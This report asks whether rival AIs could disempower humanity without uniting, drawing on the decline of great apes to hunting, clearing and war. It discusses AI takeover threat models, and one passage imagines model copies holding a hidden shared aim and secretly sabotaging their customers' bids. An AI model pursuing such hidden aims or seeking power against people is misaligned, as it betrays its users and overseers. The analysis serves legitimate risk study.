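# Whether a Stronger Species Must Act as One Bloc to Displace a Weaker One

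## The question and what acting as one bloc means

The gorilla problem is a comparison used in the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet whether wild gorillas survive now depends mostly on what people do. Machines more intelligent than people might leave humanity in a similar position. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the term in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). As quoted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he argues that people control other species because of their intelligence, so making something smarter than oneself could be a bad idea. The comparison comes up again in his December 2025 podcast interview, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). A newspaper interview two months later, Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026),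 uses chimpanzees instead of gorillas.

Other writers call it the "second species" argument. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, set it out in four steps. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) First, people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans. Second, those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals. Third, their goals will conflict with human ones. Fourth, they will therefore gain control of humanity's future, leaving humans as only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo was more confident in the fourth step, given the first three, than in the steps about agency and goals. He wrote that AIs would gain control through superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination.

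A common objection is that AIs will never act as a second species because there will be many of them, built by rival firms and bought by rival states, each with some people on its side and other AIs against it. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AIs would form a coalition against humans at all. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes a hopeful version of this argument from *Gaming the Future*, in which a variety of AIs would reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. On this view, people are safe, or at least safer, as long as no group of AIs strong enough to displace them acts together.

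Humans displaced the great apes without ever uniting against them. Farmers, loggers, hunters, miners and soldiers took the land and killed the animals, and they were often in conflict with one another. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) draws a parallel with AI, noting that chimpanzees are powerless next to humans even though no single person or institution rules the world. For Carlsmith, the danger is that humans end up without power, whether they lose it to one AI system or many. The remaining question is whether humans could also lose power to rivals who never agree on anything about them, or whether this could only happen to apes.

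### Displacement, disempowerment and misalignment

In this report, one population displaces another if it causes the other a lasting loss of land, resources or influence that the other depended on, whether or not the loss is intended. A farmer who drains a marsh displaces the frogs in it, even if the farmer never thinks about them.

Humans are disempowered when they lose effective influence over what happens to them. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. The disempowered have lost that ability, but they may have lost nothing else. Chimpanzees in a well-run sanctuary eat regularly and see a vet, but they have no power in Russell's sense, since the sanctuary closes if its donors lose interest. Disempowerment also doesn't require violence. Carlsmith notes that an AI system's main route to power could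 be largely peaceful, for example by providing goods and services that people value. One hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, is that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state.

A misaligned AI system is one whose aims differ from those its makers or users intended. Carlsmith distinguishes this from incompetence. A system that trades stocks for its owner and loses money by misjudging a share price is pursuing the intended aim, but doing it badly. A misaligned system competently pursues the wrong aim, more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation.

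Ngo and Carlsmith both argue about misaligned AI. This report considers a wider possibility, because people can also lose out to an AI-empowered faction, meaning a firm, state or other human group whose power rests largely on AI systems working for it. Those systems may do exactly what the faction says, but that doesn't help the people outside it.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The objection from rivalry is that AIs, and the humans who use them, will not displace humanity, because displacement requires a united stronger side and they will not unite. The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the two premises. People tend to debate whether AIs will unite without questioning the assumption that they would have to.

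Three claims about unity need separating:

- Displacement requires a united stronger side.
- Unity makes displacement easier.
- AIs will in fact unite.

The claim that displacement requires unity covers every case, so one clear counterexample refutes it. A counterexample would be a weaker population that lastingly lost what it depended on to a stronger population whose members had no common plan. If the apes fit that description, the claim is false. A narrower claim could still be true, such as that unity is necessary to displace a population able to negotiate, and refuting it would take a separate counterexample.

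Such examples show that displacement doesn't require unity, but they don't show whether unity makes it *easier*. There is some reason to think it would for an AI side. Carlsmith expects that copies of a misaligned system may coordinate and share information much better than human groups do, and counts this as a potentially substantial advantage. But a united side can also decide to stop and hold all its members to that decision, which is hard for rivals to do. So unity is less clearly bad for the weaker party, on balance, than it first appears.

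Whether AIs *will* unite is a forecast, and the history of apes is no evidence about it either way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, expects powerful AIs to reach agreements that keep conflict among them to a minimum. In the ideal version, as Bayesian Investor reports it, the AIs read one another's code, negotiate terms that give each as much control over the future as it could have expected to win, and adopt a shared utility function (a single numerical ranking of outcomes) that reflects those terms. Even if AIs never have utility functions, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues in the forum discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, they could still negotiate and jointly build successors whose values are a compromise between their own. He thinks this would probably be far easier for them than anything comparable is for humans. In *Won't AIs need the rule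 of law?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares find it hard to call whether one dominant AI will emerge or several of comparable ability.

These claims are easy to confuse. Humanity never decided to annihilate gorillas, yet they lost most of their territory. Cocke (2026), in *How to Avoid the Fate of the Gorilla*, retells the comparison with humans deciding to do so, in which case gorillas would stand no chance against human intelligence and coordination. That is surely right, but a reader who takes this imagined decision as the explanation for the actual decline will wrongly conclude that a stronger species is no threat unless it makes joint decisions.

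Readers could make a similar mistake with Holden Karnofsky's essay on how AI could defeat all of humanity combined. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* points out that Karnofsky takes it as a premise that the AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and that many of the routes to victory he describes seem to assume a central coordinating body. Doubting that AIs would coordinate is a good reason to set his scenario aside, but it doesn't show what would happen if they didn't.

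If displacement requires unity, then keeping AIs divided is enough to keep people safe, and having many competing developers looks attractive on safety grounds alone. Division may still help if displacement doesn't require unity, but then someone has to show separately that the rival AIs would leave people anything.

### Five degrees of coordination

"United" and "divided" are too coarse to describe how the members of a stronger side relate to one another. Two firms that sue each other every year may still belong to the same trade association and log the same forest. It helps to distinguish five kinds of relationship.

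| Degree | How the stronger actors stand toward one another | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | They do not seriously compete and they work toward the same end | A company with many offices |
| Alliance | They remain separate but agree to act together, against a third party or without it | A cartel |
| Shared exclusion | They are rivals who follow rules toward one another, and the rules give the weaker party no standing | Settlers who respect one another's fences and clear the forest in between |
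| Parallel action | They do similar things, each for its own reasons, and the effects add up | Fishing crews that separately empty a bay |
| Open hostility | They harm one another on purpose | Two armies that fight across a third people's land |

A unified bloc is a set of actors that do not seriously compete with one another and that pursue a common aim toward outsiders. A single agent always meets this definition. An alliance can come close on the matters its agreement covers, for as long as the agreement lasts. The other three degrees fall short because the actors have no common aim toward the weaker party, and often no aim toward it at all.

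Shared exclusion is the least familiar of the five. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it most clearly with two AIs that agree on who owns what and promise to leave each other's property alone unless they first strike a bargain. If humans pose little threat to them, the agreement doesn't oblige either AI to treat the Earth's resources as human property. An AI that took human property wouldn't get a bad reputation among other AIs either, just as people don't consider a man a thief for collecting eggs from his hens. Human law has long worked in a similar way, giving people elaborate property rights but giving none to animals such as the dodo. The two AIs can be fierce rivals, and neither has to plan any harm to humans.

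Rivals who keep common rules are coordinating, which could be seen as a form of unity. If every known displacement had needed such rules, a weaker requirement would still hold, that the strong must at least have a settled peace among themselves. The strongest counterexamples are therefore cases of parallel action or open hostility, where common rules are missing or have broken down.

The degrees of coordination also overlap. Two states can be at war while timber companies on both sides cut down the same kind of forest for profit. The states are hostile but the companies are acting in parallel, so it makes sense to ask about the degree of coordination only on a particular matter.

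Several critics of the second species argument say that humans dominate other animals through culture and cooperation, and owe little of that dominance to individual brainpower. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (AI Impacts, 2024) lists this among the counterarguments, and Carlsmith concedes that a single person without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. So in a sense, humans did beat the apes by coordinating. A logging company, for example, needs fellers, drivers, mechanics, banks and a written language. But this coordination is within an actor, or between an actor and its suppliers. Acting as one bloc requires the actors to coordinate with one another in how they treat the weaker side, and a logging company does not need the consent of local poachers.

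### When many machines count as one

Counting AIs is harder than counting companies because an AI is software, and its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows. Yudkowsky and Soares use "a single AI" to mean a powerful thinking system, however large, that "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows". They count separate instances working toward the same end as parts of one AI.

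The definition depends on how the parts behave, not on how many computers are running, whether the programs are identical or who pays for the electricity. It also applies fairly well to people. A company's sales and engineering departments compete over the budget, but not seriously, so the company counts as one actor. Humanity is clearly many actors, since countries go to war and companies fight price wars. There is no exact threshold for "seriously", and Yudkowsky and Soares think the question is probably more semantic than substantive. A rough threshold is enough in most cases: competition is serious when the parts would sacrifice one another's main aims to get ahead.

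A million copies of one model might each work for a different customer, and many of those customers might be business rivals. One copy drafts a bid for a building contract, and another drafts the competing bid. If each does its best for its customer, the copies compete seriously, so by the definition they are many AIs even though they are the same program.

Now suppose training has also given every copy the same further aim, which no customer asked for, and each copy would spoil its own customer's bid whenever doing so served that aim. The rivalry is then superficial, and the million copies are one AI. Someone who watched only ordinary bids would see the same behaviour in both cases, because the difference shows only when a customer's interest conflicts with the shared aim.

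A common origin therefore does not settle whether AIs would act as one bloc. In the discussion *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, one reply to Hanson is that rival AI factions may never exist, because the AIs may all have similar values, perhaps as copies of the same base model. But two copies that each want their own customer to win have the same kind of value and opposite aims. Similarity makes agreement easier to reach, probably much easier, but very similar AIs can still be enemies.

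A cartel is a simpler case. Its member firms form an alliance because they have agreed to act jointly against their buyers. They keep separate accounts, and each could profit by secretly undercutting the agreed price. Until one of them does, they act almost as a single bloc on price, while still competing on wages, research and advertising.

Petrol stations along one road may charge the same price without any agreement, because each owner checks the price across the street and matches it. This is parallel action. Buyers may end up paying about what a cartel would have charged, but competition law in most countries punishes the agreement and largely leaves the matching alone. The two look alike to the buyer. A weaker party that suffers a steady, uniform loss will often suspect a plan, and may be wrong, but the loss is just as large either way.

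### The argument in five premises

The case against the supposed need for unity, and for worrying about rival AIs, can now take an explicit form:

1. Humans displaced the great apes without coordinating as a species.
2. Conflict within the stronger side does not reliably shield the weaker side.
3. The mechanism is general: it does not depend on anything peculiar to humans and apes.
4. The mechanism can work on a weaker side that is able to bargain.
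5. Competition among AI systems and AI-empowered factions would have the same structure.

Conclusion: people could lose their power to rival AI systems and to rival human groups that use AI, with no alliance among the AIs.

The conclusion is about what could happen, not how likely it is. A reader can accept it and still think that AIs will unite, or that people will keep control of them.

The premise about apes is enough to refute the general requirement of unity. The other four extend the result from apes to people, and each answers a particular doubt. The premise about conflict, for example, answers the objection that the apes lost ground during long periods of peace among humans, and that fighting would have given them a respite. Fighting sometimes does, because soldiers can drive farmers and hunters out of a forest as well as shoot the animals in it, so the premise includes the word "reliably".

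The premise about the mechanism has to deal with a well-known weakness of the original comparison: it rests on a single case. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* observes that lions and leopards fairly often kill the chimpanzees living alongside them, though chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than either. AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and moths, and Carlsmith with chimpanzees and mice, whose fate never depended on chimpanzees. These examples rule out a general law that the smarter animal wins.

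The five premises do not need one. "Stronger" can mean simply that one side can take what the other depends on and the other cannot prevent it, whatever the source of that ability. The proposed mechanism is the external cost, a harm that falls on someone other than the actor who causes it and so does not restrain that actor. If rivals gain by taking something, and the loss falls on a party none of them has to answer to, each will keep taking it whatever the others do. This can hold for many pairs of populations, and one can check it in cases that do not involve apes.

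Apes and people differ most on the premise about bargaining. Apes cannot sign a treaty, go on strike, sell their labour or ally with one human faction against another. People can do all of these things, and rival AIs or rival AI-using states might compete for their support. A divided stronger side may be harmless to a weaker side that can play its members off against each other. The reply to Hanson mentioned above predicts that each AI faction will have human followers at first, but that these followers will become a liability as the AIs grow more powerful relative to humans. This prediction has not yet been tested, and the nearest evidence comes from human peoples caught between stronger powers.

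The remaining premise, about AI itself, matters most to the argument and has the least direct evidence. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans can control many aspects of how they build AI. In a later essay, Carlsmith reduces the species argument to the advice that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans, and calls it very far from airtight, partly because people get to build the AIs. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the gorilla gives listeners a picture of helplessness without establishing which capacities of a machine would make people that helpless. He is right that the comparison alone doesn't establish this. Humans are known to have overpowered the apes with things like axes, guns, roads and ploughs, but anyone who applies the comparison to AI has to specify which capacities would have the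 same effect on people.

Carlsmith calls the human position tenuous if basically all of the most capable AI systems seek power in misaligned ways and if such systems also drive and control most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. He does not require these systems to cooperate. AI-empowered factions would not need misaligned systems, since obedient ones would serve them just as well. But as long as the factions' leaders command their AIs, they keep their power and everyone else loses it. The leaders would lose theirs too only if they came to depend on systems that they could no longer direct, or could not switch off without falling behind rivals who kept theirs running.

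## How great apes lost ground without a common human plan

The premise about apes combines two claims, that humans caused the great apes a lasting loss and that they did so without a common plan. The first is easier to establish. The non-human great apes are chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, classes all of them as Endangered or Critically Endangered.

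### How far the numbers fell

Western chimpanzees live in West Africa, from Senegal to Ghana. *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* (Degrève, Erazo and colleagues, 2026) cites survey estimates of an 80% decline between 1990 and 2014, or roughly 6.5% a year, and a remaining population of about 52,800. The subspecies has disappeared from three of the eleven countries it used to live in, but its range shrank by only 20% over the same period, so most of the losses were probably in places that still have some chimpanzees. Mongabay's *Western chimpanzee numbers declined by more than 80 percent* (2017) reported that the IUCN responded to the finding by moving the subspecies to Critically Endangered.

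The newest figures for orangutans come from Sumatra. *Population status of Sumatran and Tapanuli orangutans* (Hadi, Siregar and colleagues, June 2026) estimates that 11,694 Sumatran orangutans remain, 19.5% fewer than in 2011. It also estimates that there are 716 Tapanuli orangutans, which scientists recognised as a separate species only in 2017. Borneo has lost far more animals. A 2018 study cited in the same paper put the loss at more than 100,000 orangutans between 1999 and 2015. *First integrative trend analysis for a great ape species in Borneo* (Santika, Ancrenaz and colleagues, 2017) combined nest counts with village interviews and estimated a 25% decline in ten years.

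Researchers rarely see the orangutans they count. The animals build nests to sleep and rest in, so survey teams walk straight lines through the forest, count the nests and convert the result into animals:

orangutans per km² = nests per km² ÷ (share of animals that build nests × nests built per animal per day × days a nest lasts)

Hadi and colleagues assumed that 89% of orangutans build nests and that each builder makes 1.8 a day. If a nest lasts 194 days, there are about 311 standing nests per orangutan. If nests in that forest lasted 285 days instead, the same count would mean about a third fewer orangutans, so the totals are less certain than they appear. The trend is more reliable because the 2011 survey used the same conversion, and any error in it affects both years alike.

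Better searching can also make a shrinking population seem to grow. Santika and colleagues list published estimates for Bornean orangutans that rise from 1,000 to 4,000 in the 1960s to above 100,000 for 2011 to 2015, although the animals were declining. Recent chimpanzee estimates have risen too. Köster, Lapuente and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Borne Pathogens*, give a population of around a million at the start of the 20th century and 172,000 to 300,000 today, but that modern range matches an estimate from 2003. The IUCN's assessment, *Pan troglodytes* (Humle, Maisels and colleagues, 2016), has newer figures for the four subspecies that add up to roughly 345,000 to 470,000, partly because surveyors had found a large population outside the known range, in the north of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Nobody surveyed chimpanzees in 1900, so the million is a rough guess, but if it is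 close, the population has fallen by at least half.

### Who clears the forest

Many of the people who clear ape habitat are smallholders who want land to grow food and crops to sell. West Africa had lost more than 80% of its original forest cover by the early 2000s, and Humle and colleagues treat the region as the worst case of farmland replacing chimpanzee forest. In the range of the Tapanuli orangutan, small-scale farming and logging account for around 70% of direct forest loss, according to Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026). A hydropower plant and a gold mine are also encroaching on this forest, and they attract more attention because their effects are sudden. *Multiple threats endanger the world's rarest great ape*, from the University of Queensland, points out that the damage from farming and logging is slower but continuous.

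Plantation companies clear larger blocks at a time, mostly for palm oil. The Tripa peat swamp in Sumatra lost about 51% of its forest between 2011 and 2023, largely to oil palm, and its orangutans fell from an estimated 212 to 52. Hadi and colleagues could not get permits to survey Tripa, so the figure of 52 comes from their model, not from nest counts there. According to Mongabay's *Major orangutan study finds Sumatran population fell nearly 20%* (2026), all of the lost forest stood on land zoned for other uses, where clearing can be legal.

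Mining companies want ore, and an open-pit mine permanently destroys the forest on its site. Oil palm growers may also clear much more forest in Africa. Humle and colleagues report that 42% of the African apes' range is suitable for the crop, and that growers are turning to Africa as suitable land in tropical Asia runs out.

### Who hunts, and what for

Humle and colleagues consider poaching a greater threat to most chimpanzees than the loss of forest. The hunters are usually after other animals, but they shoot a chimpanzee if they come across one, because it carries more meat than a duiker (a small forest antelope), or they find one caught in a wire snare. Some hunters eat the meat themselves, while others supply towns and cities, where bushmeat fetches the best price. Farmers also shoot or poison chimpanzees that raid their crops. If a chimpanzee killed in any of these ways had an infant,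 someone may sell the infant as a pet.

Mount Nimba, on the border of Guinea and Côte d'Ivoire, is a strict nature reserve that only scientists may enter. The law and local custom forbid killing chimpanzees there. Yet in the part of the reserve where Degrève and colleagues worked, which covers about 30 km² and has around 89 chimpanzees, survey teams recorded 83 signs of hunting in a year, including snares, bullet casings and camps. The hunters were mainly after smaller mammals. Some came from outside the region and may not have shared the local taboo.

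On Borneo, people kill several thousand orangutans a year and eat about half of them, according to research cited by Simon, Davies and Ancrenaz (2019) in *Changes to Sabah’s orangutan population in recent times*. People have long hunted orangutans there. Meijaard, Welsh and colleagues (2010), in *Declining Orangutan Encounter Rates from Wallace to the Present*, gathered records of hunting trips and surveys going back to the mid-19th century and adjusted for trip length and party size. In 1850 a party in little-disturbed forest could expect to meet an orangutan every second day, but by 2005 only every 13 days.

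The drop in encounters may overstate the decline in Borneo's orangutans, since they may have become shyer and modern surveyors often look for nests instead. But survey teams that looked for the animals themselves still found only about a third as many per day as the 19th-century hunters did. The decline also began long before large-scale deforestation, so forest clearing alone cannot explain it. Meijaard and colleagues conclude that hunting fits the pattern best.

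### Disease, and how much of it people caused

Apes catch human respiratory infections largely from people who wish them well. The best evidence comes from groups that researchers have habituated, or accustomed to having people nearby, so that scientists can study them or tourists can watch them. Respiratory disease is the leading cause of death among habituated wild chimpanzees, according to Köster and colleagues.

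During an outbreak among the Virunga mountain gorillas in 2012 and 2013, researchers tested droppings for two common human viruses, metapneumovirus and respiratory syncytial virus. They found these viruses in 12 of 20 samples from sick gorillas and in none of 81 from gorillas that seemed healthy. In 2014 and 2015, similar outbreaks struck two groups of bonobos, about 70 animals in all, and at least eight died. The bonobos carried a human virus and a strain of pneumonia bacteria genetically identical to one common among people in Africa.

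Köster and colleagues warn that firm proof of human-to-ape transmission is generally lacking, because few studies have tested apes and their human neighbours at the same time. Human contact also has benefits for the apes. Visitors and researchers deter poachers, and habituated animals are easier for vets to treat. Tourists who bring colds into the forest may also help pay for rangers.

At most part of the apes' losses to Ebola count as displacement by humans. Displacement means a loss that another population causes, and the virus lives in the forest and passes from ape to ape without human help. It has caused a series of mass deaths of gorillas and chimpanzees in the forests between Gabon and the Republic of the Congo, and since the early 1990s it has affected about 14% of the central chimpanzee's range. *Effects of Epidemic Diseases on the Distribution of Bonobos* (Inogwabini and Leader-Williams,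 2012) describes large areas of good forest that Ebola left without western lowland gorillas. Inogwabini and Leader-Williams suggest that wide rivers have kept the virus away from most bonobos, and that growing human travel could carry it across.

### How small losses add up

Each of these causes makes the others worse. Until the mid-1990s, much of Central Africa was roadless forest that hunters could hardly enter. Governments have since assigned almost all the unprotected dry-land forest in the central chimpanzee's range to logging companies, which have built roads that let hunters in and let traffickers take meat to distant cities. Poaching is also intense around logging and mining camps, where bushmeat is usually the main source of protein.

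Logging does much less harm where hunters don't follow it. In the Malaysian state of Sabah, in northern Borneo, people have hunted few orangutans in the central and eastern forests since the 1970s. Simon and colleagues found that large populations held steady for 15 years in the state's interior, in both unlogged and carefully logged forest. The fragmented populations among the oil palm estates of the east declined. A timber company in Central Africa that never harms a chimpanzee directly can still do more damage than one in Sabah, because hunters follow its trucks into the forest.

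Clearing forest also leads to killing. Apes that have lost their fruit trees eat crops, and farmers retaliate. Santika and colleagues cite research from Indonesian Borneo in which killings over such conflicts increased near forest that companies had recently turned into plantations. Villages also tended to hunt more orangutans for meat when the forest around them had shrunk and they were farming more land but earning less from it.

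The Sumatran survey supports the same conclusion. Forest loss explained 76% of the variation in decline among orangutan populations, but some populations did much worse than forest loss predicted. One of them, Batu Ardan, lost about 40% of its orangutans. Hadi and colleagues suspect killing. They infer this partly from the decline their model leaves unexplained, but government rescue records support it. Between 2012 and 2024, officials in the two provinces with wild orangutans confiscated 57 from private owners, and 60% of them were four years old or younger. People almost always have to kill the mother to take an infant.

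Apes breed too slowly to make up for these deaths. A female chimpanzee usually has her first infant at 13 or 14, then gives birth about every five to seven years if the previous infant survives. She may have as many as nine offspring in a long life, but only a third of them survive infancy, which leaves about three, including one or two daughters. If hunters or a virus kill many females before middle age, those females leave too few daughters to replace themselves.

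Suppose a population of 1,000 apes would grow by 1% a year if people left it alone, but hunters kill 2% of it every year, or 20 apes in the first year. The population shrinks by 1% a year and halves in about 70 years. These figures are invented, but Sumatran orangutans are declining faster, at about 1.8% a year. Twenty hunters in twenty villages could cause this decline by shooting one ape each per year. None of them would notice his own effect on the population, and none would need to know that the other nineteen existed.

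### What people did agree on

People did not act in isolation, though. A company can't plant 10,000 hectares of oil palm without a permit, a bank and a buyer, and governments took an active part in much of the clearing. In Indonesia, district governments have issued most new oil palm permits since 2000, while the national forestry ministry licenses timber plantations. In Malaysian Borneo, the state governments do both. Wich, Gaveau and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding the Impacts of Land-Use Policies on a Threatened Species*, laid maps of these permits over the range of the Bornean orangutan:

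| Use of the land | Share of orangutan range |
|---|---|
| Protected areas | 22% |
| Logging concessions in natural forest | 29% |
| Oil palm concessions, largely undeveloped | 19% |
| Timber plantation concessions | 6% |
| Neither protected nor under concession | 24% |

If people cleared everything outside the protected areas and logging concessions, about half the range would go.

Sabah comes closest to having had a single plan. In the early 1980s the state government decided to turn large areas of lowland forest into cropland, and the orangutan population collapsed. More than 10,000 disappeared between 1980 and 2000, when clearing was at its peak. But the plan was about crops and had nothing to do with orangutans. The land was originally meant for cacao, and growers switched to oil palm in the mid-1990s when it became the better crop. The orangutans would have lost the forest with either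 crop.

World markets connect people over greater distances. A European food manufacturer that buys palm oil is cooperating with a grower in Borneo, since they depend on each other through a long chain of traders, shippers and lenders. Their agreement covers the price and quality of the oil. The manufacturer would be just as happy with oil from land where orangutans had never lived, and the grower very likely would be too.

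The common policies that governments did adopt on apes were meant to protect them. National and international law protects chimpanzees in every country they live in and bans killing, capturing or trading them. Indonesia and Malaysia both protect orangutans by law. In 2007 the Indonesian government promised to stabilise all its wild orangutan populations by 2017, but the Sumatran population fell by nearly a fifth between 2011 and 2023. Much of the killing therefore broke human laws, and weak enforcement let it continue.

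Much of the clearing, by contrast, had official permission. Wich and colleagues argue that plantations in orangutan habitat violate national laws protecting species. On that view, officials were licensing companies to do what their own country's law forbade. It would be hard to say that such a state had any single plan for orangutans, including a plan against them.

The people who displaced great apes coordinated to different degrees. Permit-holders who respect one another's boundaries and clear the land inside them come close to shared exclusion, in which rivals follow rules that give the weaker party no standing, though the apes did have some standing on paper. Poachers, crop-guarding farmers and the early hunters of Borneo acted in parallel. No unified bloc appears anywhere in the record, which is enough to refute the claim that displacement always requires one.

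This evidence doesn't refute the weaker claim that members of the stronger species must at least be at peace with one another. Concessions and export markets work best under a functioning state, and much of the clearing took place in countries that had one. Grauer's gorilla is a better test because the Congo wars passed through its range.

### Cooperation within groups and against apes

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding argues, against the usual account, that humans' decisive advantage over chimpanzees doesn't come from the power of an individual brain. Chimpanzees even have better working memory. He credits humans' ability to learn language, learn readily from others and cooperate unusually well, which over thousands of years has let them accumulate knowledge and tools that no individual could have produced. Vinding is disputing the expectation that a single machine could suddenly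 outclass humanity through a better "brain" alone. But if cooperation made humans powerful, then the apes did lose to a cooperating species, and it seems wrong to say that humans displaced them without coordination.

Vinding is right that human power comes from cooperation. But he describes people as highly cooperative within their own group, which leaves open whether groups work together against a third party. A logging company doesn't need poachers' consent to cut down trees, and the companies, farmers and hunters who displaced the apes mostly had no agreement with one another about apes.

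The objection does limit what can be concluded from the ape record, which contains no case of isolated individuals, without language or inherited tools, displacing a great ape species. The members of the stronger side, whether persons, villages or firms, have to be capable enough to take what the weaker side depends on. Once they are, they need no further agreement with one another. Hunting in 19th-century Borneo suggests that the required scale can be quite small, though the evidence that hunting caused the orangutans' early decline there is indirect.

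### Displaced but not extinct

Apes still exist, and some populations are doing well. Several hundred thousand chimpanzees remain, and around 6,000 orangutans live in the Deramakot and Segama forests of Sabah. The Senckenberg natural history museum in Görlitz notes that mountain gorillas have increased under intensive conservation. Someone could reasonably argue from these cases that a species can survive losing to a stronger one.

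The great ape species have survived so far, but displacement requires only a lasting loss of land, resources or influence. Some of the apes' losses may not last, since orangutan numbers in parts of Sabah can return to their earlier level once logging stops. Losses to oil palm estates and open-pit mines are more lasting, and western chimpanzees have not returned to the three countries they disappeared from.

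The survivors have also lost control over their future. The Tapanuli orangutans live mainly in two blocks of forest, with about 514 animals in the western block and 159 in the eastern one. Their long-term survival depends on a connection between the two, which the hydropower project and its roads threaten. People will decide whether to keep that connection open, just as they decide how many rangers to hire and which forests to rezone. A decision in the apes' favour can save a population, as it did for the mountain gorillas, but a later government can reverse it.

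Bulan, a Sumatran orangutan once held by traffickers, gave birth in the wild in July 2026, seven years after conservationists released her at a reserve in Aceh province. It was the tenth confirmed birth there among reintroduced orangutans. The head of the provincial conservation agency told Mongabay that such successes can continue only if the habitat remains protected.

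## What wars among humans did to wildlife

If hostility within the stronger side protected the weaker one, wild animals should do better in war zones than elsewhere, because fighting can keep farmers, loggers and hunters away. The hardest test of this idea for apes is the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where many armed groups have fought one another in forests where gorillas live for most of the past thirty years.

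### Grauer's gorilla

Grauer's gorilla, the largest living primate, is found only in that region. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda drove hundreds of thousands of refugees across the border. The civil war that followed, from 1996 to 2003, killed an estimated five million people. New armed groups formed during the war, including village militias that defended their communities against other groups, often over access to mines. Militias and national army soldiers took control of most of the small mines in the two Kivu provinces.

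These groups were enemies, but they all needed food. Miners and fighters camped in forest far from any village and hunted the animals around them. They preferred large animals such as gorillas, which are easy to track and shoot because they move in groups on the ground.

*Catastrophic Decline of World's Largest Primate* (Plumptre, Nixon and colleagues, 2016) estimated that the gorilla population fell by 77%, from 16,900 before the war to 3,800 twenty years later. The earlier figure came from surveys in 1994 and 1995. Much of the region was still too dangerous for a normal repeat survey. The team planned to search 120 randomly chosen squares of forest, each 5 km across, but managed only 40. It added records from park rangers, community wardens and other survey walks, which gave it data on 1,061 squares. From these it modelled where gorillas were likely to live, using tree cover, altitude,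 distance from recent clearing and the pattern in neighbouring squares. It then multiplied the resulting range of 19,700 km² by an average density of 0.193 gorillas per km² to get 3,800 gorillas, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,280 to 9,050.

The figures for Kahuzi-Biega National Park, the gorillas' stronghold, come from a more direct comparison, because teams counted nests in the same sectors where others had counted them in 1994. The estimate for the park's lowlands fell by 87%, from about 6,800 gorillas to about 900.

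Later work raised the total but not the figure for the park. *Changes in Grauer's gorilla (Gorilla beringei graueri) and other primate populations* (Plumptre, Kirkby and colleagues, 2021) estimated that 6,800 Grauer's gorillas remained worldwide, based on 689 km of survey lines walked between 2011 and 2019. Many of the lines ran through the Oku forests west of the park, which had received little attention since the 1990s because of the fighting. *New Grauer's Gorilla Population Estimate* (Gorilla Journal, 2021), a summary by three of the researchers, explains that the higher total corrects the earlier estimate and does not mean the population grew. If the pre-war figure is right, the total fell by about 60%. The new survey again found a drop of around 85% in Kahuzi-Biega.

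Gorilla numbers in Oku, however, stayed roughly stable although rebels operated there too, so war alone evidently doesn't empty a forest of wildlife. The numbers look stable only because the team cut the 1990s estimate from 3,350 to 1,759 to allow for a smaller area and a different way of classifying nests.

Chimpanzee numbers also held steady across the survey area, although chimpanzees lived among the same armed men as the gorillas. They often split into small parties, which makes them harder to track, and they slip away quietly when people approach. A silverback gorilla turns to face the attacker and gets shot. Hunting explains this difference between the two apes better than forest loss does, since both lived in the same forests.

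The surveys don't show when the gorillas died, and some must have died after the war formally ended in 2003. But armed groups kept operating in the region throughout. In Salon's *An undercounted gorilla population yields hope for conservationists* (2021), Plumptre notes that rebels had been in Kahuzi-Biega for 20 to 25 years. The park's gorillas therefore declined while the people there were not at peace with one another. Their decline refutes the weaker claim, left open by the rest of the ape record, that members of the stronger species must at least have a settled peace among themselves.

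The park's highland sector, Tshivanga, did recover. It contains the park headquarters and is where tourists go to see gorillas. Tshivanga lost half its gorillas in the 1990s, when insecurity disrupted patrols against poachers. The Congolese parks authority later concentrated its guards there and revived tourism, and the population grew steadily from 2000. Counts put it at 245 in 1996 and 213 in 2015, though the later counters could not reach the far north of the sector. The region's armed groups had neither united nor made peace during the recovery. Tshivanga recovered because guards were protecting it again. Their work was dangerous, and more than 150 rangers died because of the insecurity in eastern Congo in the 20 years to 2016.

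Fighting has since disrupted this work again. RFI's *Dans le parc de Kahuzi-Biega, environ 100 hectares de forêt* (2026) reports that Kahuzi-Biega went two years without monitoring. When monitoring resumed in early 2026, staff found that people had cleared about 100 hectares between January and March. That is only 1 km² in a park of roughly 7,000 km², so poaching is probably the more urgent threat. allAfrica's *Parc National de Kahuzi-Biega* (2026) describes how the park has become a rear base for rebels, who poach and mine with the willing or forced help of local people. In July 2026 someone killed a Grauer's gorilla in Musisi village, according to allAfrica's *La direction du Parc national de Kahuzi-Biega consternée après l'abattage d'un gorille* (2026). Leral's *Le parc de Kahuzi-Biega et ses gorilles menacés par la guerre* (2026) reported in September that nobody knows how many gorillas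 the park still has.

### Militias that lived off elephants

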